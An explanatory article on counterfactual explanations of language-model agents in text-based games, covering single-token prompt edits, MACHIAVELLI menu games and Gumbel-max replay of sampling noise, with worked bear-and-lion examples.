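# Counterfactual explanation of language-model agents in text-based games

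## Text games, language-model agents and "what if" questions

In a text-based game, the player reads a description of each situation and makes each move by writing text. A language-model agent is a language model whose output a program carries out as actions in some environment. Text-based games suit such agents because both the descriptions and the moves are already text. A counterfactual explanation accounts for what an agent did by asking what it would have done in other circumstances. For example, to explain why an agent hid from a bear, we can ask whether it would have hidden from a lion. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) write that such answers help to settle responsibility and blame in autonomous systems and to find the policy that would have worked best in hindsight.

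A language model chooses its replies partly at random, and the same reply can mean different things in different scenes, so what the model would have done is hard to define.

### How a language model plays

Zork, which came out of MIT in 1977, is the standard example of a text game. The player reads about an open field and a white house with a boarded front door, types "go north", and reads what happens next. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had commercial chatbots play Zork I through a Python script. After each move, the script sent the game's output to the chatbot and entered the chatbot's next command into the game. The chatbot could read the whole conversation from the current run, which lasted at most 500 moves.

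Between description and command lies a random draw. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Write λ_v(x) for the logit of token v after the text x, the prompt. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(v | x) = exp(λ_v(x)) / Σ_w exp(λ_w(x))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sampler draws one token with these probabilities and appends it to the text, the model computes fresh logits for the longer text, and this goes on until an end marker comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a command of several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The random numbers that decide the draws are the sampling noise. For a given set of them, the command follows from the prompt and the model's weights,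 with no chance left over.

After each action, the game's program updates its records and prints a new description. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-imitation Learning for Action Generation in Text-based Games*, describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives an observation but can't see the full state of the game, including whatever lies behind closed doors. Its action moves the game to the next state and brings a reward and the next observation. A "what if" question could therefore change either the text the agent reads or the hidden state behind it.

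The moves in Gerrits's transcripts show why one would want an explanation. ChatGPT returned several times to the mailbox at the start of the game and found it empty. Before going south in a maze, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the maze has a specific solution, and then that it should drop items to mark its path or try directions systematically. Gerrits points out that these remarks are inconsistent, since a player who knows the solution does not need to search. The solution may have been in the model's training data, but the model's commentary does not establish whether it was. Asking whether the model would still have gone south in a maze with a different layout comes closer to testing this.

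### Menu games and free-text games

In Zork, a free-text game, the player may type any string, and the game's program tries to interpret it. Shi and colleagues count 697 words in the vocabulary of Zork I, which allows 697⁴, or more than 200 billion, possible four-word commands. TextWorld generates text games with controlled vocabularies, quests and layouts, while Jericho gives agents access to interactive fiction by human authors (*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). *TextQuests* (2025) uses Jericho's interface to run 25 classic titles from the publisher Infocom, including Zork.

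A menu game offers a short list of options, and the agent usually answers with the number of one of them. For example, *StoryBench* (2025) turns part of the interactive fiction *The Invisible Guardian* into 311 scenes and 86 choice points. Whether a game is a menu game depends partly on the interface. At each point in a game, Jericho can list the commands that the game recognises and that would change its state. An agent that picks from this list in Zork is playing it as a menu game.

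In a menu game the model often answers with a single token, so one can read the probability of every option from the softmax. But a token such as "2" has no meaning without its menu, and the menu changes from scene to scene. In a free-text game the words are easier to understand without context, but "take lamp", "get lamp" and "pick up the lamp" all describe the same action. Because the action's probability is spread across all its phrasings, estimating it requires sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting how often the action occurs.

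### The MACHIAVELLI games

The menu games in Pona and colleagues' experiments come from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the benchmark's size as 134 games and more than 572,000 scenarios, with 30 of the games in the test set. They are choose-your-own-adventure games. Many scenes only continue the story, and the others end with a list of actions. A language-model agent gets the text of the scene, the list and some achievements to aim for, and picks an action.

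Annotators labelled the scenes for thirteen kinds of ethical violation, four kinds of power, and disutility, meaning a loss of well-being for other characters. The definitions are questions about the player, such as whether the player lies or misleads (white lies count), breaks a promise, or enters a place without permission. Some labels overlap by design, so every killing also counts as physical harm. "Intending harm" applies only where the harm has not yet happened. A play's total for each label is the sum over its scenes.

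*Branching Narratives* (2024) treats each game as a graph and extracts triples, each made up of the text before a choice, the choice, and the text after it. This structure suits "what if" questions because the data include the labelled text of the branch that the player did not take. According to Pona and colleagues, the transitions are deterministic, so a given action in a given scene always leads to the same next scene, and they use the labels of that next scene as labels of the action. As a result, an option that sounds harmless gets the label "physical harm" if someone comes to harm in the next scene, even if an agent reading the options could not have foreseen it. Some labels are also rare. Mujtaba and colleagues had nearly 100 positive examples of killing and almost 20,000 negative ones in the data for their classifiers.

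### How researchers explained text-game agents earlier

Earlier explanations came from agents with a readable inner structure. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) trained an agent that stores what it has learned about the game as a knowledge graph, a set of facts such as "egg, is, interactable". At each step an attention mechanism gives every fact a weight, and a template turns the facts with the highest weights into a sentence, so the explanation for "take egg" is "egg is interactable". *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games* (2020) had already applied this kind of attention to such graphs. To explain whole plays, the system estimates from hundreds of saved runs which steps depend on which, and explains taking the egg by the later step of opening it. In a study with 40 participants,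 the graph-based sentences did better than snippets of the game's own text on confidence, understandability and human-likeness, but the explanations of whole plays tended to fail where many paths led to the same end. *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* (2021) and *Learning Symbolic Rules over Abstract Meaning Representations for Textual Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) describe agents that learn logical rules, which can be read as reasons for an action. A rule shows which conditions the action depended on, whereas a high attention weight on the egg leaves open whether the agent would have acted differently without it. Peng and colleagues say that they do not generate counterfactuals. A general-purpose language model comes with neither the graph nor the rules.

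### Three levels of causal question

Pona and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small menu game. In the observed situation, s, an agent in the woods sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the changed situation, s′, a lion is approaching in the jungle. Option 2 now means facing the animal, while options 1 and 3 are both cautious. The original example has no numbers, so the probabilities in this table are only illustrative.

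| Option | Meaning in s (bear) | Probability in s | Meaning in s′ (lion) | Probability in s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | face it | 0.2 | cautious | 0.2 |
| 2 | hide (the agent's choice) | 0.5 | face it | 0.4 |
| 3 | run | 0.3 | cautious | 0.4 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning, which Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* are often blurred in work on language models. Association concerns patterns in recorded data, such as how often the agent hid in past plays when there was a bear. This frequency can mislead about causes, because perhaps only agents that made bold moves earlier reach the bear, and those moves are still in the prompt. An intervention consists of putting the agent into s′ and sampling its choice. This gives the interventional distribution, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in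 the table, which would be the same whether the agent had hidden from the bear or fought it. A counterfactual takes into account what happened. It concerns what this agent, having hidden from the bear, would have done on the same occasion if it had been in s′.

To answer at the third level one needs a structural causal model. This is a set of equations of the form

X_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i)

in which each variable X_i is a function of its direct causes PA_i (its "parents") and of a noise term U_i, together with a probability distribution for the noise. For an agent in a game, Pona and colleagues write

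A_t = f_A(S_t, U_t^A) and S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, U_t^S)

where A_t is the action at step t and S_t the state, which in their version comprises the prompt and the model's parameters. A counterfactual then takes three steps.

1. Abduction: infer from the observed action a which values of the noise could have produced it. By Bayes' rule, P(u | s, a) = P(a | s, u) P(u) / P(a | s). Since the action follows from s and u without further chance, P(a | s, u) is either 1 or 0. Abduction therefore strikes out every noise value that would have led to another action and rescales the rest.
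2. Change: put s′ in the place of s and leave the mechanisms as they were.
3. Prediction: compute the action in s′, with the noise distribution from the first step.

Without the first step the result is just the interventional distribution.

The answer depends on the equations, which the agent's behaviour does not determine. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two models can agree on every interventional distribution and still define different counterfactuals. The bear and lion example shows how much they can differ. Suppose that a single random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, decides the choice. In s, values below 0.2 give option 1, values from 0.2 to 0.7 give option 2, and higher values give option 3. The agent hid, so u lay between 0.2 and 0.7. If the ranges in s′ run in the same order, with option 2 from 0.2 to 0.6, then four fifths of the values that remain after abduction give option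 2, and the agent would have faced the lion with probability 0.8. But option 2 in s′ could instead have the ranges from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.7 to 0.9. Its probability in s′ is still 0.4, so fresh samples of the agent's behaviour would follow the same distribution, but the probability that this agent would have faced the lion is now 0.

Deciding between the two requires knowing the exact procedure that turns random numbers into tokens, which a record of the agent's choices does not contain. Ravfogel and colleagues assume a procedure based on Gumbel noise. They defend this choice by pointing to its simplicity and to the use of similar models in research on human decisions.

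### Two meanings of "counterfactual explanation"

In much of machine learning, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that alters the output. Formally, for a model f and an input x, one looks for the x′ that minimises some distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). An example is "if the text had said 'rabbit' where it said 'bear', the agent would not have hidden". Pona and colleagues instead start with the change and ask what the same agent would have done, given what it was seen to do.

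The smallest-change definition suits a classifier that always returns the same output for the same input, but applying it to an agent that samples its moves first requires defining what counts as a different output. Changing the bear to the lion lowers the probability of option 2 from 0.5 to 0.4, where it ties with option 3. Judged by the most likely token, the output has barely changed, but the token that made the agent hide from the bear now makes it face the lion.

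The choice of what to change is separate from the choice of level at which to infer the answer. A researcher can replace a token in the prompt, replace a token in the model's output and let it continue from there, alter the model's weights, or put the agent in a different situation. Swapping "bear" for "lion" in the prompt would leave the old menu in place, with option 2 still meaning to hide, whereas s′ is a different situation with its own menu. The researcher can then infer the answer at the level of tokens, by asking which noise values made the model write "2", or at the level of meaning, by asking what follows from the agent's having been cautious.

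These choices can be combined in any way. Ravfogel and colleagues alter a model's weights or internal representations and infer at the level of tokens. Pona and colleagues alter internal representations in one experiment and a single prompt token in another, but infer at the level of meaning in both. A "token-level counterfactual" is therefore one that infers or reuses the sampling noise of each token, regardless of what was changed.

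In the bear and lion example, we change the situation to s′ and ask what this agent would have done there. The level of inference is still open. The interventional distribution gives a probability of 0.4 for facing the lion, but it does not take into account that the agent hid from the bear. Someone who expects the agent to choose "2" again would want to raise that figure, while someone who expects it to be cautious again would want to lower it.

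## The case for changing single tokens in the prompt

One way to find out why the agent hid from the bear is to change a single word of the scene and run the model again. If the agent mostly stops hiding once "bear" becomes "deer", the word "bear" mattered to its choice. This method changes only the prompt, while a different method changes a token in the model's output and replays the sampling noise.

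### Scoring the words of a scene

Write x for the prompt, a for the action that the agent took, and x[i→w] for the prompt with the word w in place of its i-th word. The score of this edit is

score(i→w) = log P(a | x) − log P(a | x[i→w])

and a positive score means that the original word made the action more likely. The agent in the woods hides with probability 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this falls to 0.1 when "bear" becomes "deer" and to 0.48 when "woods" becomes "forest". The scores, in natural logarithms, are 1.61 and 0.04, so the choice depended heavily on the animal and hardly at all on the word for the place.

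Deleting the word instead of replacing it gives the leave-one-out score. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the same formula for larger units of text. A replacement gives a more specific explanation because it includes the alternative, for example that the agent hid because the animal was a bear rather than a deer. Deleting "bear" leaves "A stands on the path", which no longer describes a situation.

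A researcher can also record whether the chosen action changes. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes both kinds of measure for agents in TextWorld. One equals 1 if the agent picks the same action after the original and the altered game text, and 0 otherwise. The other measures how likely the originally recorded action remains.

### Searching for the smallest edit

One can search for the smallest edit that changes the outcome instead of scoring every word. An early example comes from BabyAI, a grid world in which a virtual agent carries out commands such as "go to the green ball". Tolkachev, Zdancewic and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Natural Language Interfaces*, used a parser that turned commands into programs and failed on wording outside its grammar. When a user typed a command and demonstrated the intended result, their search returned the sentence closest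 in meaning to the command, among those in the grammar that produced this result. For "Go to the blue circle", it returned "Go to the blue ball". The parser correctly handled 50.8% of commands from users who saw such explanations, compared with 10.2% from users who saw none. The figure was 46.2% when the explanations ignored the user's wording, so most of the gain came from seeing any valid command.

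That parser always gave the same output for the same command. A language model that samples can give different outputs for the same prompt. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) therefore count the output as changed when the frequency of an outcome crosses a threshold. Their search applies to the bear scene as follows.

1. Sample the agent's action several times from the original prompt and go on only if it hides more often than the threshold, say 40% of the time.
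2. Mask each word in turn with underscores, sample again, and note how often the agent hides.
3. Report every word whose masking brings the frequency below the threshold.
4. Combine the remaining words into pairs and then larger sets, and test these in the same way until time runs out.
5. Skip any set that contains a smaller set that already works.

Goethals and colleagues tested the search on two small models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B. In one experiment, the models continued news headlines, and a classifier judged whether the stories leaned politically right. The explanations averaged just over one word. For a headline in which RFK Jr. challenges Trump to a debate, OLMo wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" lowered the count to 0, but masking "to" lowered it almost as much, to 1.

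With only ten runs per edit, chance alone can make a word look influential. If a headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time, ten fresh runs of the unchanged headline would fall below the threshold of 5 in 10 about one time in six, by a binomial calculation that is not in the paper. Even if masking had no effect, a search through ten words would therefore report at least one word about five times in six. Goethals and colleagues did check their results on new headlines. They chose the 100 headlines richest in the 20 words that had appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency. OLMo continued these with right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines, so the search had found at least some words with a real influence.

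### What speaks for the method

Each rerun is a real intervention, so the researcher observes what the model does with the changed text and does not have to assume anything about how random numbers turn into tokens.

If the model always picks its most probable token, rerunning it on the changed prompt gives the exact counterfactual action, because sampling noise doesn't affect the action and there is nothing to infer by abduction. If the agent samples its actions, the rerun gives only the interventional distribution.

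The result also identifies a place in the text without relying on the model's own account of its reasons, which can be wrong. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted words one at a time from the reasoning of four models on questions from three benchmarks. If a deletion changed the most probable next token, they asked the same model whether deleting that word would make a difference. Depending on the benchmark, the two Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3% to 79.7% of these words, and the two Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. An agent's own explanation could therefore leave out words that affected its action.

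The top token can change even when the effect on probabilities is small. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant" became the top token at 12.1%. A model that samples would have written "complete" only about one time in seven before the deletion. For such a model, the change in probability is more informative than the change of the top token.

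The method also takes little compute. Scoring n words takes n reruns, and Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that fewer are often enough. Under an assumption about the stability of the output, the number of runs needed to estimate all the scores to within an error proportional to ε grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, regardless of prompt length. For long playthroughs, *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a two-stage search that first finds the earlier steps that mattered and then alters single sentences within them.

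### Scenes the game would never show

Changing a token can produce text that the game would never print. If "bear" becomes "deer" but the next sentence still mentions a growl and claws, the agent responds to an incoherent scene. The game itself also still contains a bear, so the edit shows at most the agent's next action, not how play would have continued.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) had the same problem with images in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained a network to change a frame of an Atari game as little as possible while making the agent choose a different action. One frame it generated for Seaquest contains two submarines, which never occurs in the training data. On a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), participants rated the generated Space Invaders frames 4.00 on average and real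 frames 4.97.

A slightly unrealistic frame can still explain more than a realistic one that differs from the original in many ways. In a second study, participants had to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that could not see its own ship. From videos alone, 17 of 30 participants identified the flawed agent, and after seeing the generated frames, 27 did. Another 30 participants saw real frames in which the agent had acted differently, and their correct answers fell from 19 to 14, a drop that chance could explain. These real frames often differed from the observed one in many ways, which made it hard to see what had changed the action.

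For text, it is easier to have both. A second language model can rewrite the scene so that the growl and the claws disappear along with the bear. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), GPT-4 produced 300 pairs of requests for mobile-network simulations in this way, changing chosen settings and keeping the rest. One can also admit only sentences from the game's own grammar, as Tolkachev and colleagues did. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids edited texts altogether and removes the information in a token by calculation. In effect, this averages over the tokens w that could have stood in its place:

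P(a | rest of prompt) = Σ_w P(w | rest of prompt) · P(a | rest of prompt with w)

Tokens that would be odd in that position get little weight. However, a fluent rewrite changes several words together, so one cannot attribute the effect to a single word.

### Words that hide each other's effect

Suppose the scene mentions both a bear and a growl, and the agent hides with probability 0.5 if either or both words are present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting only "bear" or only "growl" leaves the probability at 0.5, so each word gets a leave-one-out score of zero, although deleting both lowers the probability by 0.4.

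Text games often repeat information, which can make the influence of any one passage hard to measure. A room description returns whenever the player looks around, and earlier moves stay in the prompt. Experiments on other material show how large the effect can be. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines documents in which the same fact appears twice. ContextCite, a method that deletes random parts of the input and fits a linear model to the results, gave the passage with the fact an average rank of 13.0 when there was a copy, compared with 2.7 in controls. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every agent in a team has an identical copy and all leave-one-out scores fall to zero.

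Redundancy may also explain a mixed result for language-model agents. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 records of agents using software tools and labelled the earlier message or tool result that mainly caused each action. They compared leave-one-out with a method that reveals the record piece by piece and measures how much each piece raises the action's probability. On AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first for 60.2% of the unsafe actions, against 35.1% for the other method. For actions that served the user's task, the figures were 37.2% and 62.1%. If later steps repeat the user's request, deleting the original removes little information, but the piece-by-piece method still measures the request's effect when it first appears.

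The remedy is to edit several words at once. For the bear and the growl, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, can divide the joint effect by averaging each word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added. Whichever word comes first contributes 0.4 and the other nothing, so each gets 0.2. The search by Goethals and colleagues directly finds parts of a prompt that must be changed together. One of their prompts contained the sentences "Any infringement on dog ownership is immoral" and "Any use of coercion against a person's dog is immoral". Masking both lowered OLMo's average score for negative sentiment from 0.99 to zero, but masking either one alone did not reach the threshold. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with their size, however, and a scene of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

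### Small edits and large changes of meaning

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the situation has changed. Replacing "awake" with "asleep" in a sentence about the bear removes most of the danger. A full paraphrase leaves the danger unchanged, even though it replaces nearly every word.

Models also react to changes that hardly affect the meaning. When Goethals and colleagues replaced the 20 influential words in their headlines with synonyms or close descriptions, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the share of right-leaning stories fell from 49.8% to 31.4%. Jiang and colleagues showed annotators 150 words that affected the next token but whose influence the model had denied. The annotators rated 87% of them as superfluous to the reasoning. A word with a high score therefore influenced the action but may not be a reason for it.

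The effect of changing a single token should be compared with the effect of harmless edits. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that inserting a neutral sentence into an agent's reasoning changed its preferred action at 9.6% of the points tested. If replacing "bear" with "deer" changed the action no more often than that, the replacement would explain nothing. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) sampled an agent 100 times from the same game state, and then again after translating the game into German. The shift in action probabilities gives a baseline for how much wording alone can affect the agent's choice.

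Larger edits to instructions have the opposite problem, because they combine several changes. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that when the model received an additional instruction text in BabyAI-Text, a text version of BabyAI, turns rose from 7% to 28% of its actions and the rate of repeated actions fell from 0.740 to 0.627. The paper credits a tip in the added text, which said that repeating an action makes no sense if the observation stays the same. But the text also stated the goal and described each action. Deleting its sentences one by one would show how much the tip contributed.

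In free-text games, an edit can also make the agent phrase the same action differently, which lowers the probability of the original command. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes this weakness in scores based on exact wording. Counting all phrasings of an action together avoids this problem.

### Edits to the menu

In a menu game where the agent faces a bear, changing "2. Hide" to "4. Hide" renumbers the option without changing the agent's situation. The probability of the token "2" would fall to nearly zero even if the agent hid as often as before, so the score must measure the probability of the option, whatever its number.

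A model may also favour a number or a position in the list regardless of what the option says. To separate this from a preference for hiding, one can shuffle the options and average over the orders:

P̄(hide) = (1/K!) Σ_π P(number of "hide" in order π | x_π)

where K is the number of options and x_π is the prompt with the options in order π. Three options have six orders. Suppose that one agent writes "2" half the time and the other two numbers a quarter of the time each, whatever the options say, and that another hides half the time wherever the option stands. On the original menu, both hide with probability 0.5. After shuffling, the first agent's average falls to 1/3, while the second agent's stays at 0.5. Comparing the shuffled averages for "bear" and "deer" then shows the effect of the animal, free of any habit about positions.

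Researchers already use such controls in tests of agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes runs that change only the order of the action labels. The paper notes that if a model's behaviour changes in these runs, it does so "for no informational reason at all". *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) renames the keywords that agents use to act. In the household text game ALFWorld, "ACTION" becomes "MOVE" in one version and the meaningless "z2" in another, while the task stays the same.

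Shuffling works because every order contains the same options, so hiding is always listed under some number. But reordering the options doesn't show which one in the lion scene corresponds to hiding from the bear.

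## The case for replaying the sampling noise token by token

An agent that samples its moves can choose differently when it is run again on the same scene. The agent in the woods picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so two independent runs of the same bear scene end in different choices 62% of the time (1 − 0.2² − 0.5² − 0.3²). If the agent hides from the bear in one run and picks another option when it faces the lion in the next, either the change of animal or the random draw may be the cause.

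Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel and colleagues, working independently, therefore make the change while keeping the random numbers of the original run. They attribute any remaining difference to the change. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model writes that its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. If the model samples afresh after "blue", it may continue with "Thanks for asking", even without any edit. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and keep the original random numbers, it continues with "It is the color of lavender".

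Many fresh runs would average out the chance differences, but they would only give the interventional distribution.

### The Gumbel-max rule

To hold the draw fixed, we need a rule that turns random numbers into a token for any set of probabilities. Both groups apply the Gumbel-max rule at each position in the text.

1. For every token v in the vocabulary, draw a number u_v uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute g_v = −log(−log u_v). This is Gumbel noise, and nearly nine in ten of its values lie between −1 and 3.
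2. Add g_v to the token's log-probability.
3. Write the token with the largest total.

token = argmax_v [log P(v | x) + g_v]

The rule picks each token with exactly its softmax probability, so a model that uses it behaves like one that samples in the usual way. One can also add the noise to the logits instead of the log-probabilities, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

The table shows one invented draw of the noise, used first in the bear scene and then in the lion scene.

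| Option | Noise | Log-probability in s | Total in s | Log-probability in s′ | Total in s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | −1.61 | −1.80 | −1.61 | −1.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.69 | **−0.02** | −0.92 | **−0.25** |
| 3 | 0.37 | −1.20 | −0.83 | −0.92 | −0.55 |

With this noise, the agent picks option 2 in both scenes. If the noise for option 3 had been 0.80, the agent would still have hidden from the bear, but in the lion scene it would have picked option 3, with a total of −0.12.

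Sampling rules that don't use Gumbel noise can produce the same probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues justify Gumbel noise with a theorem about rules that add independent noise from the same distribution to each logit and choose the option with the largest total. With more than two options, such a rule reproduces the softmax probabilities only if the noise is Gumbel.

### Recording the noise or inferring it

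Chatzi and colleagues record the state of the random number generator before each token. A state is only a few integers, so this takes less memory than saving the noise, which has one value for every token in the vocabulary. To replay a run, they keep the output up to the edited position and insert the edit. For each later position, they restore the saved state, regenerate the noise, add it to the new log-probabilities and choose the token with the largest total. The edit and the saved states therefore determine a single text. Restarting the generator from the same seed would not be enough, because the first regenerated token would receive the random numbers originally used for the first token of the run.

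A researcher who has only the text must infer the noise. This is the abduction step, and Ravfogel and colleagues carry it out by hindsight Gumbel sampling. For each position in the observed text, the procedure is:

1. Compute the logits λ_v from the text before that position.
2. Draw a total for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ_w exp(λ_w).
3. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit, cut off so that it stays below the observed token's total.
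4. Subtract each token's logit from its total. The remainders are noise values that could have produced the observed text.

Replay then works as before, with fresh noise for any positions past the end of the observed text. Step 2 is correct because the size of the largest total does not depend on which token has it.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, had already used this kind of inference to ask which simulated sepsis patients would have survived under another treatment policy. They also mention a simpler method, drawing noise at random and discarding draws that do not produce the observed outcome. For a token with probability 0.001, this takes a thousand draws on average.

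Replaying the recorded noise gives one answer for the lion scene, while inferring the noise gives a distribution of answers, because many noise values could have led the agent to pick option 2.

### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose the Gumbel-max rule because it has a property that they call counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities in the observed situation and q those in the changed one, and suppose that the agent picked option i. Stability requires that, for every other option j,

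if q_i / p_i ≥ q_j / p_j, then the agent does not switch to j.

The agent can switch only to an option whose probability rose relative to that of its original choice. The Gumbel-max rule satisfies this because the noise stays the same. If option i had a higher total than option j before the change, and its log-probability rose by at least as much as j's, its total is still higher.

Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A and B. The probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and that of B falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A model that wrote A would certainly write A again. If it had written B, stability would allow it to switch to A, and under the Gumbel-max rule it would keep B with probability 0.75.

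Whether an explanation should have this property is a separate question, and Gumbel-max is not the only rule that has it.

### What replay predicts for the lion

We can now calculate how likely the agent that hid from the bear is to pick option 2 again. With the same noise in both situations, it picks option i both times if, for every other option j,

log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j and log q_i + g_i > log q_j + g_j.

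Both hold exactly when g_i exceeds g_j + log m_j, where m_j is the larger of p_j/p_i and q_j/q_i. This is itself a Gumbel-max draw, in which option i has weight 1 and each other option has weight m_j. Option i therefore wins in both situations with probability 1/(1 + Σ m_j), as Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*. Dividing by p_i, the probability of the choice that we observed, gives

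P(i again) = 1 / [p_i (1 + Σ_{j≠i} max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i))]

For option 2, the two maxima are max(0.4, 0.5) = 0.5 and max(0.6, 1) = 1, so the result is 1/(0.5 × 2.5) = 0.80.

The other two options share the remaining 0.20. Let E_j = exp(−g_j), which follows a standard exponential distribution. The option with the largest log p_j + g_j has the smallest E_j/p_j. An agent that picked option 2 in front of the bear therefore picks option 1 in front of the lion if E_1 lies between 0.4E_2 and 0.5E_2 and E_3 is greater than 2E_1. Integrating over these values and dividing by 0.5 gives about 0.04, which leaves 0.16 for option 3. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for each possible choice in front of the bear. These figures are a worked example and do not come from any of the papers.

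| Choice in s | Option 1 in s′ | Option 2 in s′ | Option 3 in s′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Option 2 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Option 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not known | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the new menu, "2" means facing the animal, so learning that the agent hid from the bear raises the probability that it would have faced the lion from 0.40 to 0.80.

Stability alone determines this figure. Only option 2's probability fell, so no agent that picked option 1 or 3 can switch to it. All of its 0.4 probability in the lion scene must therefore come from agents that already picked it in front of the bear, and 0.4/0.5 is 0.80. One of the two single-number samplers described earlier gave a probability of 0, but it violates stability because it sends every agent that faced the bear to option 2. Only the split of the remaining 0.20 depends on the Gumbel noise.

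Under the Gumbel-max rule, observing a choice can never make the same token less likely than it would be in a fresh run. To prove that P(i again) is at least q_i, we have to show that

p_i q_i (1 + Σ_{j≠i} max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i)) ≤ 1.

Multiplying out turns each maximum into max(p_j q_i, q_j p_i), which is at most p_j q_i + q_j p_i. The left side is therefore at most

p_i q_i + (1 − p_i) q_i + p_i (1 − q_i) = 1 − (1 − p_i)(1 − q_i),

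which never exceeds 1.

Replay also makes the two runs agree much more often overall. The run in the lion scene gives the same option number as the run in the bear scene 36% of the time with independent noise and 88% of the time with the same noise. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) proves a general lower limit of (1 − D)/(1 + D) on the agreement rate with shared noise, where D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Here D is 0.1, so the runs must agree at least 81.8% of the time.

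### Experiments with recorded noise

Chatzi and colleagues tested replay on two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In their main example, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for an island that grants a wish and loses everyone she loves. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the text diverged after a few words, and the island now granted eternal youth. With the original noise, the second sentence stayed the same word for word, but the story changed after that, and Maeve's wish brought back her lost love.

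The two versions first differ in the third sentence, where the original has "Lyra finally spotted" and the replay has "she finally spotted". A likely reason is that the noise is tied to a token, not to the token's role in the story. The noise at that position had favored "Lyra", which does not make "Maeve" any more likely to be chosen. After that, each new word changes the probabilities of the next. The new name did lead to the happy ending, but perhaps only through a series of near-ties between candidate words, which would be a weak explanation of the plot. Two other small edits also changed the ending. Renaming the ship introduced a rival captain who defeats Lyra, and replacing "sea" with "blue" reunited her with a lost love. But deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words, from a captain "haunted by the what-ifs" to one "lost at sea".

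In a larger test, they had the models answer 2,000 questions from a collection of real chats. In each answer they replaced one random token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, which gave 4,000 edited answers per model. They compared the regenerated text with the original by length-adjusted edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For both models, replay produced text closer to the original than fresh sampling did.

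On Llama, they also tried a sampler that does not guarantee stability. It uses a single random number per token and a fixed order of the vocabulary. Replaying its noise also gave texts closer to the original than fresh sampling did, though not as close as with Gumbel noise. Some of the similarity therefore comes from simply reusing the noise, and the Gumbel-max rule adds more. However, similarity doesn't show that a replayed text is the correct counterfactual, because no one can observe, without choosing a sampler, what the model would have written.

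The third experiment tested for bias. The models generated census records for fictional people, with attributes in a fixed order from age and sex to income and education. After excluding records with zero income, Chatzi and colleagues had 114 people from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They changed a person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. In one version, they held everything between sex and income fixed to measure the direct effect of sex on income. In the other, they let attributes such as occupation change too.

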